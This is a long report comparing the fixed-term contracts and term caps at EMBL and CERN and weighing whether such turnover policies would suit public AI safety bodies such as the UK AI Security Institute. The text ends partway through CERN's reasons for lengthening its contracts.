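# Fixed-term contracts and deliberate staff turnover in public research laboratories, and whether they suit AI safety

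## What a turnover staffing model is

In a turnover staffing model, most staff work on fixed-term contracts and the employer expects them to leave when those contracts end. Hospitals do this with trainee doctors, and universities with postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), who hold short research posts after the doctorate. A few public research laboratories extend the practice to senior scientists, technicians and administrators. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) requires nearly all its staff to leave within nine years. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, starts everyone on a temporary contract and later gives some of them permanent posts by competition.

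Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety bodies, which test and study advanced AI systems for serious risks. These bodies also have to decide how long their researchers should stay, and a policy that suits a biology laboratory may not suit them.

### The contracts

A fixed-term contract is an employment contract with an end date. It may be renewable, so the length of one contract is a poor guide to how long a person can stay. A term cap limits the total time a person may work for the employer, however many contracts they hold. Group leaders at EMBL, who run their own research teams, have both. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, they start on a five-year contract and can stay for up to nine years as staff members if the laboratory's Scientific Advisory Committee reviews them favorably.

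CERN staff start on a fixed-term contract, which CERN calls a limited-duration contract. It too has a cap, eight years in total, according to CERN's *Contract Types*. An indefinite contract has no end date, although the employer can still dismiss the holder. Moving from a limited-duration contract to an indefinite one is called conversion. At CERN, conversion depends on the person's function and on a competition with no guarantee of success.

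Fellowships and secondments are easy to confuse with fixed-term staff posts. A fellowship is a short post for someone early in a career, meant partly as training. CERN's fellowships last at most three years. CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007, updated 2016) define fellows as graduates who work there to continue their professional development, while staff members hold a post and can build a career. A secondment is a temporary posting from an employer to which the person returns, whereas a staff member at the end of a fixed term has no job to go back to. CERN's visiting associates are similar to people on secondment. CERN does not employ them, and with few exceptions they need the consent of a home institution, such as an employer or a university.

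### Planned departures, resignations and lapsed grants

Suppose a scientist leaves a laboratory after six years. The cause may be planned turnover, where her employer fixed the date when it hired her, as a matter of policy, and would have kept to it even if her work was excellent and the budget healthy. She may instead have resigned because a company offered her more money or because she could not stand her manager. The quit rate is the yearly rate at which staff leave by choice, before any contract ends, and an employer can influence it but not set it. Or the grant that paid for her post may have run out. In that case, perhaps nobody wanted her to go, but the funder had paid for only a few years of work and the laboratory could not promise more.

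People who argue about turnover often confuse these cases. When policy sets the departure date, the laboratory can recruit a successor early and arrange for the two to overlap, and the scientist can plan her next move. A resignation leaves only weeks or months for the same work. Short funding may not produce turnover at all, since a researcher can spend fifteen years in one building on a series of insecure two-year contracts. Evidence that such researchers are unhappy or give up science is therefore weak evidence against a term cap, and a laboratory's success under a cap is no argument for short grants.

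In practice the causes overlap. EMBL held 432 external grants in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and a scientist there on grant money could face both a cap and a lapsed grant. Resignations also affect how much a cap matters. If a fraction *q* of staff resign each year, the share of recruits who stay long enough to reach a cap of *T* years is (1 − *q*)^*T*. With a nine-year cap and illustrative quit rates, about 39% of recruits would reach the cap if 10% of staff resigned each year, but fewer than 8% would if 25% did. A long cap therefore changes little in a place that people leave quickly anyway.

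### What employers hope to gain, and what they pay

CERN's governing bodies explain in the preamble to the staff rules why they use both limited and indefinite contracts. They want limited contracts to adjust staff numbers to the phases of a project, to give more young scientists and technicians professional experience, and to benefit from those recruits' knowledge of the latest developments. They want indefinite contracts because CERN's projects are long and complex and need "the highly specialized professional knowledge of a stable staff".

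The training argument is partly that turnover trains more people per post. A post that one person holds for a 36-year career trains one person, while the same post under a nine-year cap trains at least four. The argument from new ideas is that recruits have learned current methods in other laboratories and have no stake in the old methods.

The benefit that a director notices most is probably the freedom to change the laboratory's direction. EMBL had 1,256 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. Even if all of them stayed nine years, about 140 posts would fall vacant each year, and the director could move each post to another subject without dismissing anyone. Staff costs made up 67% of the laboratory's spending that year, so a director who controls the posts controls most of the budget.

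The remaining aim is specific to laboratories funded by several countries. Member states want something in return for their money, and staff who bring their expertise home can be part of that return. CERN encourages its staff to do this, and EMBL tells the governments that fund it that "new talent and tools migrate home".

Staff turnover also has several drawbacks, the most obvious being the time people spend learning the job. CERN limited its temporary staff contracts to five years in 2009. According to its *Staff Contract Policy*, CERN reviewed the limit in 2014 and concluded that many key posts needed long initial training and that longer contracts would give a better return on it. A year of training takes up a fifth of a five-year contract but an eighth of an eight-year one. Laboratories with high turnover must also recruit continually. EMBL treats recruitment and retention as a top priority,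 which its *HR Excellence in Research* links directly to its system of limited contracts.

Lost knowledge is the drawback of turnover that is hardest to measure. Institutional memory is what an organization can do or recall because of its staff and its records. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by working with someone who has it. When someone leaves, the records stay, but their tacit knowledge stays only if a colleague has already learned it.

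### EMBL and CERN

European scientists conceived EMBL as a counterweight to American dominance of molecular biology, and it opened in 1974, according to EMBL's *Timeline*. It now has sites in Heidelberg, Hamburg, Grenoble, Hinxton, Barcelona and Rome. Its researchers study life from single molecules to ecosystems. It also trains scientists and runs services for outsiders, including databases that received an average of 122 million web requests a day in 2025. It had 1,990 full-time equivalent staff, including 282 postdocs and 232 doctoral students. Regular contributions from its 29 member states made up 44% of its €373.6 million income, and most of the rest came from grants, donations and other receipts. Germany, the United Kingdom and France pay the largest shares.

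CERN builds and runs particle accelerators, above all the Large Hadron Collider, for physicists who mostly work elsewhere. CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025 Appendices* (2026) list 12,639 of these users, compared with 2,575 full-time equivalent staff on CERN's own budget. At the end of 2025, about 35% of staff members held limited-duration contracts, and another 1,235 people were fellows or in the graduate program. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) gives revenue for 2025 as CHF 1,438 million, about 85% of it from member states. CERN now has 25 member states and puts their contributions for 2026 at CHF 1,232 million.

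CERN and EMBL are intergovernmental organizations created by treaty, and they write their own staff rules outside national employment law. CERN's Council, made up of representatives of its member states, adopts the Staff Rules, and the Council's Finance Committee adopts the more detailed regulations. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Disputes go first to an internal system, which CERN reformed in the summer of 2026. According to the CERN Staff Association's *News*, an outside lawyer now chairs each panel, alongside two CERN colleagues. Fellows at EMBL pay no national tax on their salaries and contribute to the laboratory's own social security system.

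This legal position makes a strict cap easier to keep, because national law often restricts such caps. In the United Kingdom, for instance, an employee with four years on successive fixed-term contracts normally becomes permanent unless the employer can justify a further fixed term. A national institute that wanted EMBL's rule would have to deal with such laws, whereas a new treaty organization could probably write the rule into its statutes.

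### Public AI safety bodies in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is among the largest of these bodies. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. Its researchers test leading AI models before and after release, including whether a model can help with cyberattacks and whether it behaves as its developers intended. They also research remedies, and the institute has more than £15 million for grants to outside teams. It is small compared with EMBL, so losing one specialist is likely to leave a larger gap.

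Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In budget slides from June, NIST (2026) put spending on CAISI at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28.0 million. IFP, a think tank that argues for a larger center, gives the operating budget as $15 million, though the two figures may not count the same things. CAISI evaluates models, including Chinese ones such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but its work isn't limited to safety. The focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March include the spread of American AI through the economy and abroad, and competition with China. CAISI may also lose the ability to publish its results. In June, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings.

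Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. All of these are national. As of October 2026 there appears to be no international AI safety laboratory, meaning one that several governments fund and that employs its own researchers under its own rules. It remains a proposal, often called "a CERN for AI". The Resource for AI Science in Europe, which launched in 2025 with European Commission backing, supports the use of AI in scientific research, which is a different purpose.

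### The next employer

A molecular biologist who leaves EMBL can go to a university, a hospital, a drug company or another public institute in any of dozens of countries. People who leave CERN also work in a range of fields, and AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* lists software, information technology, engineering and finance among them. Someone who has spent years testing the most advanced AI models has a narrower job market. The employers most likely to want that skill, and to pay the most for it, are the frontier companies whose products the laboratory tests, meaning the few that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

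EMBL also works with industry, and its technology-transfer arm helped arrange collaborations with 49 industry partners in 2025. But unlike EMBL's scientists, staff at the UK institute have the job of finding dangerous faults in companies' products. People already move between the institute and those companies, and its chief technology officer and chief scientist both led teams at OpenAI.

The institute also depends on the companies' goodwill. It has no regulatory power, as The Star notes, so it relies on them to let it test models before public release. The institute says it has privileged access to the companies' development approaches, while The Star reports that its researchers receive no information on how the top models are trained. On either account, the researchers see models that competitors have not seen. A company would have reason to show them less if it expected a rival to hire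 them the next year.

### Three positions and five disputes

Supporters of a hard cap think everyone should leave after a set number of years, however good they are, because exceptions accumulate until the laboratory can no longer renew itself. Supporters of a mix would start everyone on a fixed-term contract and keep some permanently, chosen by competition, for the work that takes longest to learn. Supporters of permanent staffing would give researchers indefinite contracts from the start or soon after, and rely on resignations, secondments and visitors to bring in new people.

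If the laboratory works on AI safety, they part on five questions:

1. Whether an end date puts off good candidates, or draws in people who would never join a public body for life. Some staff at the UK institute already call their time there a "tour of duty".
2. How much a laboratory forgets when its staff rotate, and whether overlap between staff, good records and a small permanent core can make up for it.
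3. Where leavers go, and whether the public that paid for their training gains from it or a handful of companies do.
4. What they carry with them. Former testers might bring careful habits into a company, or they might mainly bring knowledge of how the tests work and how a model could pass them.
5. What they may disclose. A post-employment restriction is a rule that limits what former staff may do or disclose after they leave. CERN has such rules, some of which last three years and others without limit, but its staff do not spend their days with the unreleased products of competing companies.

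## EMBL: nearly all staff leave within nine years

In 1965, nine years before EMBL opened, the scientists planning it decided that most of its staff should hold temporary contracts. They saw staff departures as part of the laboratory's purpose, and a later director turned their preference into a fixed limit on years of service. The fullest account of the reasoning is *Twenty Years On* (1994), EMBL's own anniversary history. It explains the case for a hard cap well but is a poor source on the drawbacks.

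### The 1965 proposal

The idea for EMBL came from a 1962 meeting in Geneva between Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who had turned to biology, and Victor Weisskopf, then the director of CERN. They worried that new American laboratories were drawing away Europe's best scientists, and Szilard suggested that biologists copy CERN and share a laboratory. The Nobel laureates James Watson and John Kendrew joined the discussion that December. The next summer a larger group decided to form the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of scientists, to promote the plan.

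An EMBO committee presented its proposal in Paris in 1965. Most staff would work at the laboratory for a limited time and then return to the research systems of their own countries, which EMBL describes as a novel idea at the time. The committee had four reasons:

1. Newcomers would bring a constant supply of fresh ideas.
2. The laboratory could adapt quickly when the science changed.
3. Young scientists would find more independent posts in Europe, which would help to reverse the emigration to the United States.
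4. Europe would gain a pool of highly trained molecular biologists. The planners thought this the most important reason.

These reasons don't all support the same contract. To get fresh ideas and flexibility, a laboratory needs vacant posts, which it can create by keeping its best people and letting the others go. To give Europe a pool of trained scientists, it must let its best people leave too, or national institutes would receive only those it had chosen not to keep. Only the training aim therefore calls for a limit that ignores merit, and EMBL's directors relied on that aim when staff asked for exceptions.

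Governments took until 1973 to sign the agreement that created EMBL. Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom worried that the laboratory would be too big and expensive and might take money and people from their own laboratories. *Remembering the moment EMBL was established* (Papanikolaou and Stanescu, 2023) describes the same concern, that a central laboratory might "draw away" each country's best scientists.

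Temporary contracts reduce the part of this worry that concerns people. A country that loses a young biologist to Heidelberg can expect to get her back a few years later, or to get a biologist from another country, with more skills and contacts. The planners dealt with the worry about money separately, by proposing a smaller laboratory in 1969 and spreading its growth over several years. They did not invent the temporary contracts to reassure ministers, since the contracts were in the plan well before these negotiations. But the ministers would probably have found it harder to fund a laboratory that hired their best people for life.

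The same fear came back in the early 1980s, when EMBL wanted to train doctoral students and some universities thought it would take their best ones. Lennart Philipson, the Swedish virologist who became EMBL's second director in 1982, promised the member states that he would admit no more than 20 to 25 students a year. EMBL had hoped to award the doctorates itself but left that to the national universities. Philipson later decided this had worked out better, because professors in the member states had to read the theses and so learned how good the laboratory was.

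### Young scientists, partly by default

Kendrew, EMBL's first director, hoped to recruit a few senior scientists and build the staff around them, but hardly any would give up an established position for a laboratory that did not yet have a building. He also wanted few ranks and refused to tempt anyone with a fiefdom. He ended up filling EMBL with people in their early thirties, who were easier to get, he recalled, because they didn't have such entrenched positions. He and his Scientific Advisory Committee asked their contacts in Europe and the United States for promising names, and Kendrew courted the candidates himself.

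These scientists came mainly for independence. Daniel Louvard, a French cell biologist, arrived in 1978 at 30, when it was "unthinkable" in France for someone so young to run a laboratory. He worried that French biologists would forget him while he was away. Björn Vennström, who came in 1983, had found that a young scientist in Sweden couldn't fund a competitive research group without financial support from a senior scientist.

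The best-known work of this period was by Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, who searched systematically in the late 1970s for mutations that disrupt the development of fruit-fly embryos. They shared the Nobel Prize for it in 1995, when both were working elsewhere. Their success is good evidence for giving young scientists independence, but not for the nine-year limit, which EMBL did not yet have. They might have done the work just as well on contracts without an end date.

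### Philipson's rule

When Philipson arrived, most staff had fixed-term contracts, but there were no clear rules for extending them. The first generation of young scientists was starting to leave. Some staff thought the time limits made it harder to hire senior scientists and stopped the laboratory from keeping its best young ones. Philipson replied that permanent contracts, however tempting, undermined the laboratory's training function. He put nearly all staff on short contracts that EMBL could renew after a review, for up to nine years in total.

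Both objections had merit. Kendrew had already struggled to recruit senior scientists, and a firm end date can't have made the job more attractive to someone with a professorship at home. Philipson didn't deny that EMBL would lose its best young researchers, and the 1994 history describes it as a place that intentionally "loses" its best scientists in order to advance molecular biology throughout Europe. The disagreement was about how to judge the laboratory. Someone who counted EMBL's own discoveries would have wanted to keep Louvard, though his later role directing research at the Curie Institute in Paris might have been better for European biology as a whole.

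Philipson's word for permanent contracts, as the history reports it, was a good one, because each exception is tempting when considered alone. The director knows the scientist who wants to stay and can picture the work he will do, whereas his replacement is a stranger who may disappoint her. If she and her successors make enough exceptions, the posts fill up with people who were all worth keeping, and there is no room for anyone new. With a fixed limit, she doesn't have to make the comparison. This is probably the best argument for a hard cap over letting managers judge each case, though it is an inference from Philipson's reply, and he may not have had it in mind.

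The laboratory flourished under him, but the number of scientists also more than tripled in his eleven years, and several countries joined and brought new money. A growing laboratory has new posts to fill even if nobody leaves, so it's impossible to tell from his tenure how much of the laboratory's flexibility came from the cap.

Fotis Kafatos, who became director in 1994, wanted to start a developmental biology program at Heidelberg while keeping the main laboratory the same size. He proposed to pay for most of it by shrinking four successful programs as their groups left or changed direction. In a laboratory with permanent staff, he would have had to wait for retirements or dismiss people who were doing good work.

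Kafatos also explained that nine years was long enough for a group leader to try something new instead of "settling for safe science", and short enough for her to move to a national institution while she was still highly productive. The laboratory's figures fit this account. Group leaders in 1994 had arrived at an average age of 32.7 and typically stayed six or seven years, so they left at about 39 or 40. One who arrived at the average age and stayed all nine years would still leave before she turned 42, with more than half her career ahead of her. The typical stay also suggests that many group leaders left before they had to, perhaps because scientists on fixed-term contracts take a good offer when it comes.

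He also argued that turnover made people work together, because a small group that will exist for only a few years can't become self-sufficient and so asks its neighbors for the skills it lacks. Louvard remembered it the same way, and said that nobody could carry on a project without help from others. But Louvard was talking about small groups, which EMBL had for reasons other than turnover. Since the laboratory has always had both small groups and turnover, we can't tell from its experience which did more to make people work together.

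### What a group leader gets today

According to EMBL, group leaders start on a five-year contract that includes six months' probation. Outside scientists on the Scientific Advisory Committee then review each group before its leader can stay longer. A group leader can leave after five years because of a poor review, but the nine-year limit applies however good her work is.

Kafatos wrote that the most sought-after young scientists would accept a clearly impermanent position only if conditions were unusually good and they could start at once. EMBL therefore pays for the group leader, a technician, about two doctoral students and a year of a postdoc's time, which is enough for a group of four or five people without outside grants. It charges no overheads, runs expensive equipment centrally, and helps to move existing laboratories to its sites. This support matters more under a time limit, because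 a group leader who takes a year to set up her laboratory spends a ninth of her time at EMBL on it, or a fifth if a bad review means she leaves after five years.

Angus Lamond, a British biologist who became a group leader at EMBL in 1987, said that he could concentrate on research there when he didn't think his record was strong enough to compete for grants. By the time he accepted a professorship at Dundee, he had published the papers he needed to apply for them.

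Four institutes in Helsinki, Oslo, Umeå and Aarhus use the same contract of five years plus four. Their joint policy paper, the Nordic EMBL Partnership's *The benefits of the “EMBL group leader model”* (2020), argues that a university can justify unusually generous support because it isn't committing itself to the person for life. The partners think nine years is also long enough to give some stability to people who are raising a family. Their best-known example is Emmanuelle Charpentier, a group leader in Umeå whose work there contributed to the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9. Her case is good evidence that excellent scientists will take such a post, but it doesn't show whether she would have done less in a permanent one, and the partners are promoting their own scheme. They admit that group leaders have weaker formal ties to university teaching, although they say that most of the difference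 disappears because group leaders volunteer to teach.

### Administrators have the same limit

The cap also applies to staff who are not researchers. Science Business' *EMBL is seeking an International Relations Officer* advertises a fixed-term contract that EMBL may extend after a review, up to a total of nine years. EMBL set the same limit when it was recruiting a head of human resources. The ombudsperson, who hears staff complaints in confidence, has a five-year term that EMBL can extend to nine, according to Ombuds Blog's *Job Posting* (2024).

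The reasons given in 1965 don't fit these jobs very well. Europe doesn't need EMBL to supply its human resources managers, and few administrative jobs change as fast as molecular biology. Fairness may be a reason, since it would be awkward for permanent administrators to tell scientists that they had to leave. A fixed term is easier to justify for the ombudsperson, because someone who can't hope for a longer career at the laboratory has less reason to please its managers.

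Doctoral students and postdocs have separate, shorter contracts. In 1994 students stayed for three or four years and postdocs for at least two. EMBL describes the present limit for group leaders as nine years "as a staff member", so earlier years as a student or postdoc apparently don't count. Someone who held all three positions could therefore spend considerably longer at EMBL.

### Who stays longer

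In 1994 a small minority of EMBL's faculty were exceptions, holding what Kafatos called rolling tenure, meaning indefinite or open-ended contracts. These went to Senior Scientists, and Kafatos defended them as the source of the continuity that research programs need. Max Perutz, a Nobel laureate who had been involved in planning EMBL since the early 1960s, praised it for giving tenure to only "a tiny proportion of its staff".

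According to EMBL's *Senior Scientists*, this group now advises the director on whom to appoint and promote to the faculty, and meets with the heads of units six times a year. If its members still have open-ended contracts, a few permanent staff have a large say in choosing the many on fixed terms. This preserves knowledge of what makes a good appointment, but it also lets the same small group keep that influence for a long time.

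Some people have stayed for decades. Kai Simons came from Finland in 1975, aged 35, expecting to go home after three years. He was still at EMBL in 1994, running the cell biology program, and a former colleague quoted in *Alumni Impact Report 2017* (Miller and Hadley, 2017) dates Simons's move to Dresden to 2000. The report also mentions a personal assistant who worked at EMBL from 1974 to 1998. According to EMBL (2026), Stephen Cusack has spent 46 years at its Grenoble site and became head of the site in 1989. This year he received the laboratory's Lennart Philipson Award.

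All three arrived before Philipson made his rule, so they may have kept the terms they came with. But Giulio Superti-Furga joined in 1991, well after the rule, and Miller and Hadley list him as a team leader from that year until 2004. He might have had an exemption, or the thirteen years might include time as a postdoc. An open-ended contract doesn't necessarily mean a long stay. Elisa Izaurralde became a Senior Scientist but left after seven years for the Max Planck Society.

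Staff have little power to change this. The EMBL Staff Association, which dates from 1976, takes part in reviews of employment terms and can observe meetings of the Council, where the member states sit. Zadissa (2018), then the association's co-chair, explained in *EMBL Staff Association role and status* that EMBL did not allow it to represent individual employees. The challenges she listed included the association's budget and its communication with staff, but not the length of contracts. That is weak evidence that staff accept the cap, because she was describing the association's role, and people who will leave in a few years anyway have little reason to fight the cap.

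The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization hears disputes between international organizations and their staff. The *ILOAT 107th Session Case Review Table*, from FICSA, a federation of international civil servants' associations, includes EMBL among those organizations. There appears to be no judgment on the nine-year limit.

### Databases that outlast their staff

The cap is easiest to defend for a research group, which can close when its leader goes, but EMBL also runs databases that have to stay open. In 1980 it became the first organization to fund a central collection of DNA sequences. The collection grew into the European Bioinformatics Institute at Hinxton, near Cambridge, which EMBL created in 1993. The institute shares the collecting of sequences with American and Japanese partners. If the nine-year limit had applied from the start, a post created in 1980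 would have had at least six holders by now.

Kafatos called the database irreplaceable but did not propose longer contracts for the people who ran it. He expected the European Union to pay for much of the growth in the database's services, so some of the staff would depend on grants that could end in less than nine years, for reasons unrelated to the turnover policy.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the institute's engineers and curators, the people who check and annotate the entries, have open-ended contracts today. The institute can replace people in important jobs, since in 2026 EMBL introduced a new team leader for the technology behind Ensembl, its platform for genome data. Turnover may also harm a database less than it harms laboratory work, because much of what a curator knows ends up in the entries, where the next curator can read it. The reasons someone wrote the software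 in a particular way are less likely to survive, unless that person wrote them down or worked for a time beside a successor.

EMBL's example gives limited support to the idea that any long-lived service can run on nine-year contracts. Its databases have survived for more than four decades under a general policy of turnover, but more of their staff may be exempt from the nine-year limit than the rule implies.

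### What EMBL can show for it

By 1994, more than 180 former EMBL group leaders, staff scientists and postdocs had become professors, lecturers or group leaders elsewhere. The number is hard to interpret because the history doesn't give the total who had left. Twenty years later, two studies examined former staff more systematically.

For the smaller study, *EMBL and the research career* (2014), the consultancy Technopolis Group interviewed 30 alumni about how their time at EMBL had affected their careers. Almost all described it as a very positive experience. They most often mentioned better scientific skills, and some valued the international network most. Many thought they had advanced their research in a way that would not have been possible otherwise. But 30 people are a tiny share of the alumni, and the study had no comparison group of similar scientists who had worked elsewhere. The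 interviews also covered the effect of a stay at EMBL rather than the effect of having to leave, and a scientist could value her time there but still think it was a mistake to make her go.

EMBL ran the larger study itself. In early 2015 it invited 3,684 members of its alumni association to answer a survey, and 1,232 (33%) completed it. Miller and Hadley report that 71% of respondents worked in academia or a research institute, and 217 people (about 18%) worked in industry, mostly in drug and biotechnology companies. Among former scientific and technical staff, 79% had worked on collaborative projects since leaving, and 77% of those had done so with EMBL staff or other alumni. Over 70% of respondents said that EMBL had inspired them to introduce something new in their later workplaces, such as a research program or a facility.

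The survey gives some support to the aim of keeping trained scientists in Europe. EMBL knew where 4,803 of its 7,178 alumni were living, and 81% of these were in Europe, against 13% in the Americas. But nobody knows how many of them would have stayed in Europe without EMBL. The training argument looks weaker for staff who aren't scientists, because only 26% of former administrative and support staff worked in academia, compared with about 76% of former scientific staff.

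Miller and Hadley take the response rate as a sign of the alumni's strong engagement with EMBL, and point out that the respondents resembled alumni in general by nationality, country, job and site. The most likely bias remains, because people who join an alumni association tend to have liked the place, and those who answer its survey probably liked it even more. The 1,232 respondents were about 17% of all alumni, and the rest could have quite different views. EMBL also designed the survey to measure the impact of alumni "as advocates", not to find out how many had wanted to stay or what they had lost by leaving.

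Some former staff return, which is another sign that people leave on good terms. Tony Hyman was a group leader at EMBL from 1993 to 1999, and according to EMBL (2026) he came back as its director in March 2026.

### Who offers the permanent jobs

If other laboratories had copied the nine-year rule exactly, that would be some evidence that it works, but few alumni have tried. In the 2015 survey, 13% of respondents had introduced a new administrative structure or a policy on recruitment or turnover that EMBL had inspired. Large institutes that borrowed the idea have tended to alter it. Paul Nurse, who led the Francis Crick Institute in London and had advised EMBL for many years, described the Crick's plan as an extension of EMBL's approach, but he gave its early-career group leaders up to twelve years.

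At the Curie Institute, Louvard gave young scientists five years to run a group, after which they had to compete for more space and a bigger team. Those who lost would have to move their research elsewhere, but they would keep their jobs, because all of them were already permanent employees of CNRS, the French national research agency. He thought this security allowed them to take on long-term projects, and that the competition would give France some of the mobility it lacked.

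His scheme highlights that EMBL can refuse its scientists permanent posts because it can rely on other employers to provide them. When Lamond was about to leave, he said that EMBL had given him a start, that the national system would take over from there, and that he thought this was how it should work. An AI safety laboratory could copy the nine-year limit without much difficulty, but it would also need public employers with permanent jobs for people who know how to test AI models.

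## CERN: short first contracts and a competition for permanent posts

EMBL's founders wanted to supply Europe with trained biologists, so they planned for staff to leave. CERN has to keep very large machines running for decades, so it has a reason to keep staff. In the preamble to the Staff Rules, CERN's governing bodies defend limited contracts because projects change and young people need experience, and indefinite contracts because the projects are long and complex.

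These reasons apply to different kinds of work. CERN may not need a technician after he has installed the equipment he was hired for, but someone has to understand the cooling system for as long as the accelerator runs. CERN's argument is weak because many jobs combine both kinds of work. The technician who installed the equipment may be the only person who knows why it vibrates. The governing bodies don't explain in the preamble how to decide which people to keep.

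CERN says that staff who stay should be able to make a career there "as far as possible", but that they must adapt as its requirements change. EMBL, by contrast, changes direction by replacing people. An engineer who has built one accelerator can probably learn to build the next. Retraining a specialist in a technique that nobody uses any more is harder, and no contract rule can ensure that it works.

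CERN can also keep a stable staff because its users, who outnumber staff by about five to one, come and go, bringing ideas and methods from their own universities. A public AI safety body that keeps unreleased models to itself has no real equivalent to these visitors, though the UK institute's grants to outside teams serve some of the same purpose. Without visitors like CERN's, such a body would probably need more turnover among its own researchers than CERN does.

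### Students, graduates and visitors

CERN does much of its training through short non-staff posts. According to CERN, internships last one to six months and student posts two to fourteen months, and doctoral students can do their thesis research there. Graduates and research fellows are more senior, and their contracts usually last two years but can last three.

CERN's fellowships used to be more like university fellowships. According to CERN's *The Fellows, Associates and Students Programmes* (2010), people applied to the program, not for a particular job, and a committee that met twice a year chose about 150 of them. About 30% were research fellows, and those in particle physics could work on any topic. CERN assigned the applied scientists and engineers to projects.

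The graduate program now also covers ordinary office jobs. CERN's *Administrative Assistant (EP-AGS-SE-2025-165-GRAE)* (2025) advertises a post for someone with a school diploma, no degree and at most two years' experience. CERN's *HR Data Analyst (HR-CBS-RA-2026-73-GRAP)* (2026) is for people with a master's degree and two to six years' experience, or a doctorate and at most three years' experience. Neither post is open to anyone who has had a fellow or graduate contract at CERN, so nobody can restart the three years by moving to another department.

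The same month, CERN was recruiting an administrative assistant for its staff, in *Administrative Assistant (IR-DS-RH-2025-180-LD)* (2025). This job also started with a two-year contract, and the two closing dates were eight days apart. The graduate could stay on that contract for at most three years and could not use it to compete for a permanent post, whereas the staff member could compete for one and stay for up to eight years without winning it. The duties may well have differed, but the type of contract probably mattered more than the job title to someone choosing between the two.

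CERN had 370 fellows in 2009, and at the end of 2025 it had 1,235 fellows and graduates, roughly one for every two members of staff. Some of the growth probably comes from the wider range of jobs. About 65% of staff members now hold indefinite contracts, which would be around 1,700 people. CERN also counts fellows and graduates as employees, and on that basis a little under half of its employees have permanent jobs.

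Fellows seem to have liked their two-year posts. CERN began surveying departing fellows in 2008, and by 2010 about 80% had rated their supervision good or very good, while 99% of those who replied would recommend a fellowship to others. This is good evidence that such posts can work as training. It has little bearing on staff contracts, because fellows expect to leave, while staff members may have spent years hoping to stay.

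For a time, CERN found it harder to recruit fellows than to keep them satisfied. In 2006 its selection committees had too few good applicants, especially in engineering and technology. CERN sent posters to about 400 universities and advertised online, and applications rose, though press attention to the start of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) may also have helped. Three years later it added a training scheme for engineers, because people outside CERN still thought the fellowships were for physicists. Despite its fame, CERN had to work to attract engineers to short posts, even without having to compete with AI companies' salaries.

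Experienced people can also work at CERN without joining its staff. In 2009, CERN had 140 project associates: engineers, scientists and technicians on secondment from other scientific institutes. Their employers kept paying them and had to take them back, and they could stay for at most three years. Commercial firms could not send anyone. An AI safety laboratory with the same rule could not borrow staff from the frontier AI companies, which employ many of the people it would most want.

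### The limit on staff contracts

Staff members' first contracts can differ in length. The assistant's contract was for two years, while CERN's *Procurement Officer (IPT-PI-2025-147-LD)* (2025) offers five. Both have the same maximum, which CERN changed in 2009 and again in 2015.

| In force from | First contract | Longest total | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | Up to 4 years | 6 years | 9 years for work needed to complete the LHC or similar projects; part-time contracts could also run past 6 |
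| August 2009 | Up to 5 years | 5 years | Longer only for people the Council appoints, such as heads of department |
| March 2015 | Up to 5 years | 8 years | CERN decides on each extension, and none is automatic |

The 2006 rule suited a laboratory in the middle of a construction project. Most people could stay for six years, but the Director-General could extend this to nine for those needed to finish the LHC. By 2009 the machine was nearly ready, so there was less reason to let its builders stay longer than others.

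The managers who took over that year proposed a single contract length of five years. According to CERN's *Staff Rules & Regulations 11th Edition Proposed amendments to Chapter II* (2009), they thought five-year contracts would give CERN a better return on its investment and staff more stability than four-year ones. They ruled out extensions so that contract lengths would be more uniform. CERN's *Standing Concertation Committee* (2009) records that management and the Staff Association agreed on the proposals.

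The change lengthened the first contract but shortened the longest possible stay. A recruit in 2006 was sure of at most four years but might stay for six, while a recruit in late 2009 could usually count on five and no more. This made stays more predictable and stopped managers from using extensions to put off deciding whether to keep someone. But CERN could no longer keep a person for an extra year or two when it had no permanent post to offer.

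### Why five years was too short

CERN reviewed the rule in 2014, after five years of recruiting under it and a full cycle of LHC shutdown and operation. It gave five reasons for allowing longer contracts.

The first was the long training that many key posts need. CERN wanted longer contracts only for those posts. It thought shorter ones might suit some rotational posts better, and it criticized the existing rule as "one size fits all".

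The LHC's timetable was another reason. The machine runs for several years and then stops for a long period of maintenance and upgrades. In 2014 the whole cycle took about five years, the same as a contract, so an engineer who arrived at the start of one shutdown would reach her limit as the next one began. She would have spent her first months learning how to take the machine apart and put it back together, and someone else would have to do it the next time. She could try to train a successor before she left, but there would be no shutdown in which to show him the work. With a contract of up to eight years, she could work on two shutdowns.

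This may be the most useful of the five reasons for other laboratories, because it suggests how to choose a limit. Staff should stay long enough to complete the laboratory's main cycle of work at least twice, once to learn it and once to use and pass on what they learned. For a body that tests AI models, the cycle might be the release of a new model, which companies now do several times a year. A researcher there could see many cycles in three years, so this argument would not support long contracts for routine testing, though it would for slower work such as maintaining a secure computing system.

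CERN also found that career prospects were a significant reason why people turned down its job offers. It expected longer contracts, though still limited to eight years, to help most in recruiting experienced people in mid-career. CERN didn't publish the number of refusals, so we can't tell how large the problem was. But the finding is more credible because CERN had an interest in defending its own contracts.

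The fourth reason was a ceiling on permanent posts. CERN had promised its Council to keep the number of indefinite contracts at a set level, and because of its staff's ages few of those posts would become vacant, so it expected to have far fewer to award. Longer limited contracts let it keep people in fields where it had trouble recruiting without going over the ceiling. They were partly a substitute for permanent jobs that CERN could not offer, and a staff member who had hoped for one might be disappointed with eight years of temporary work instead.

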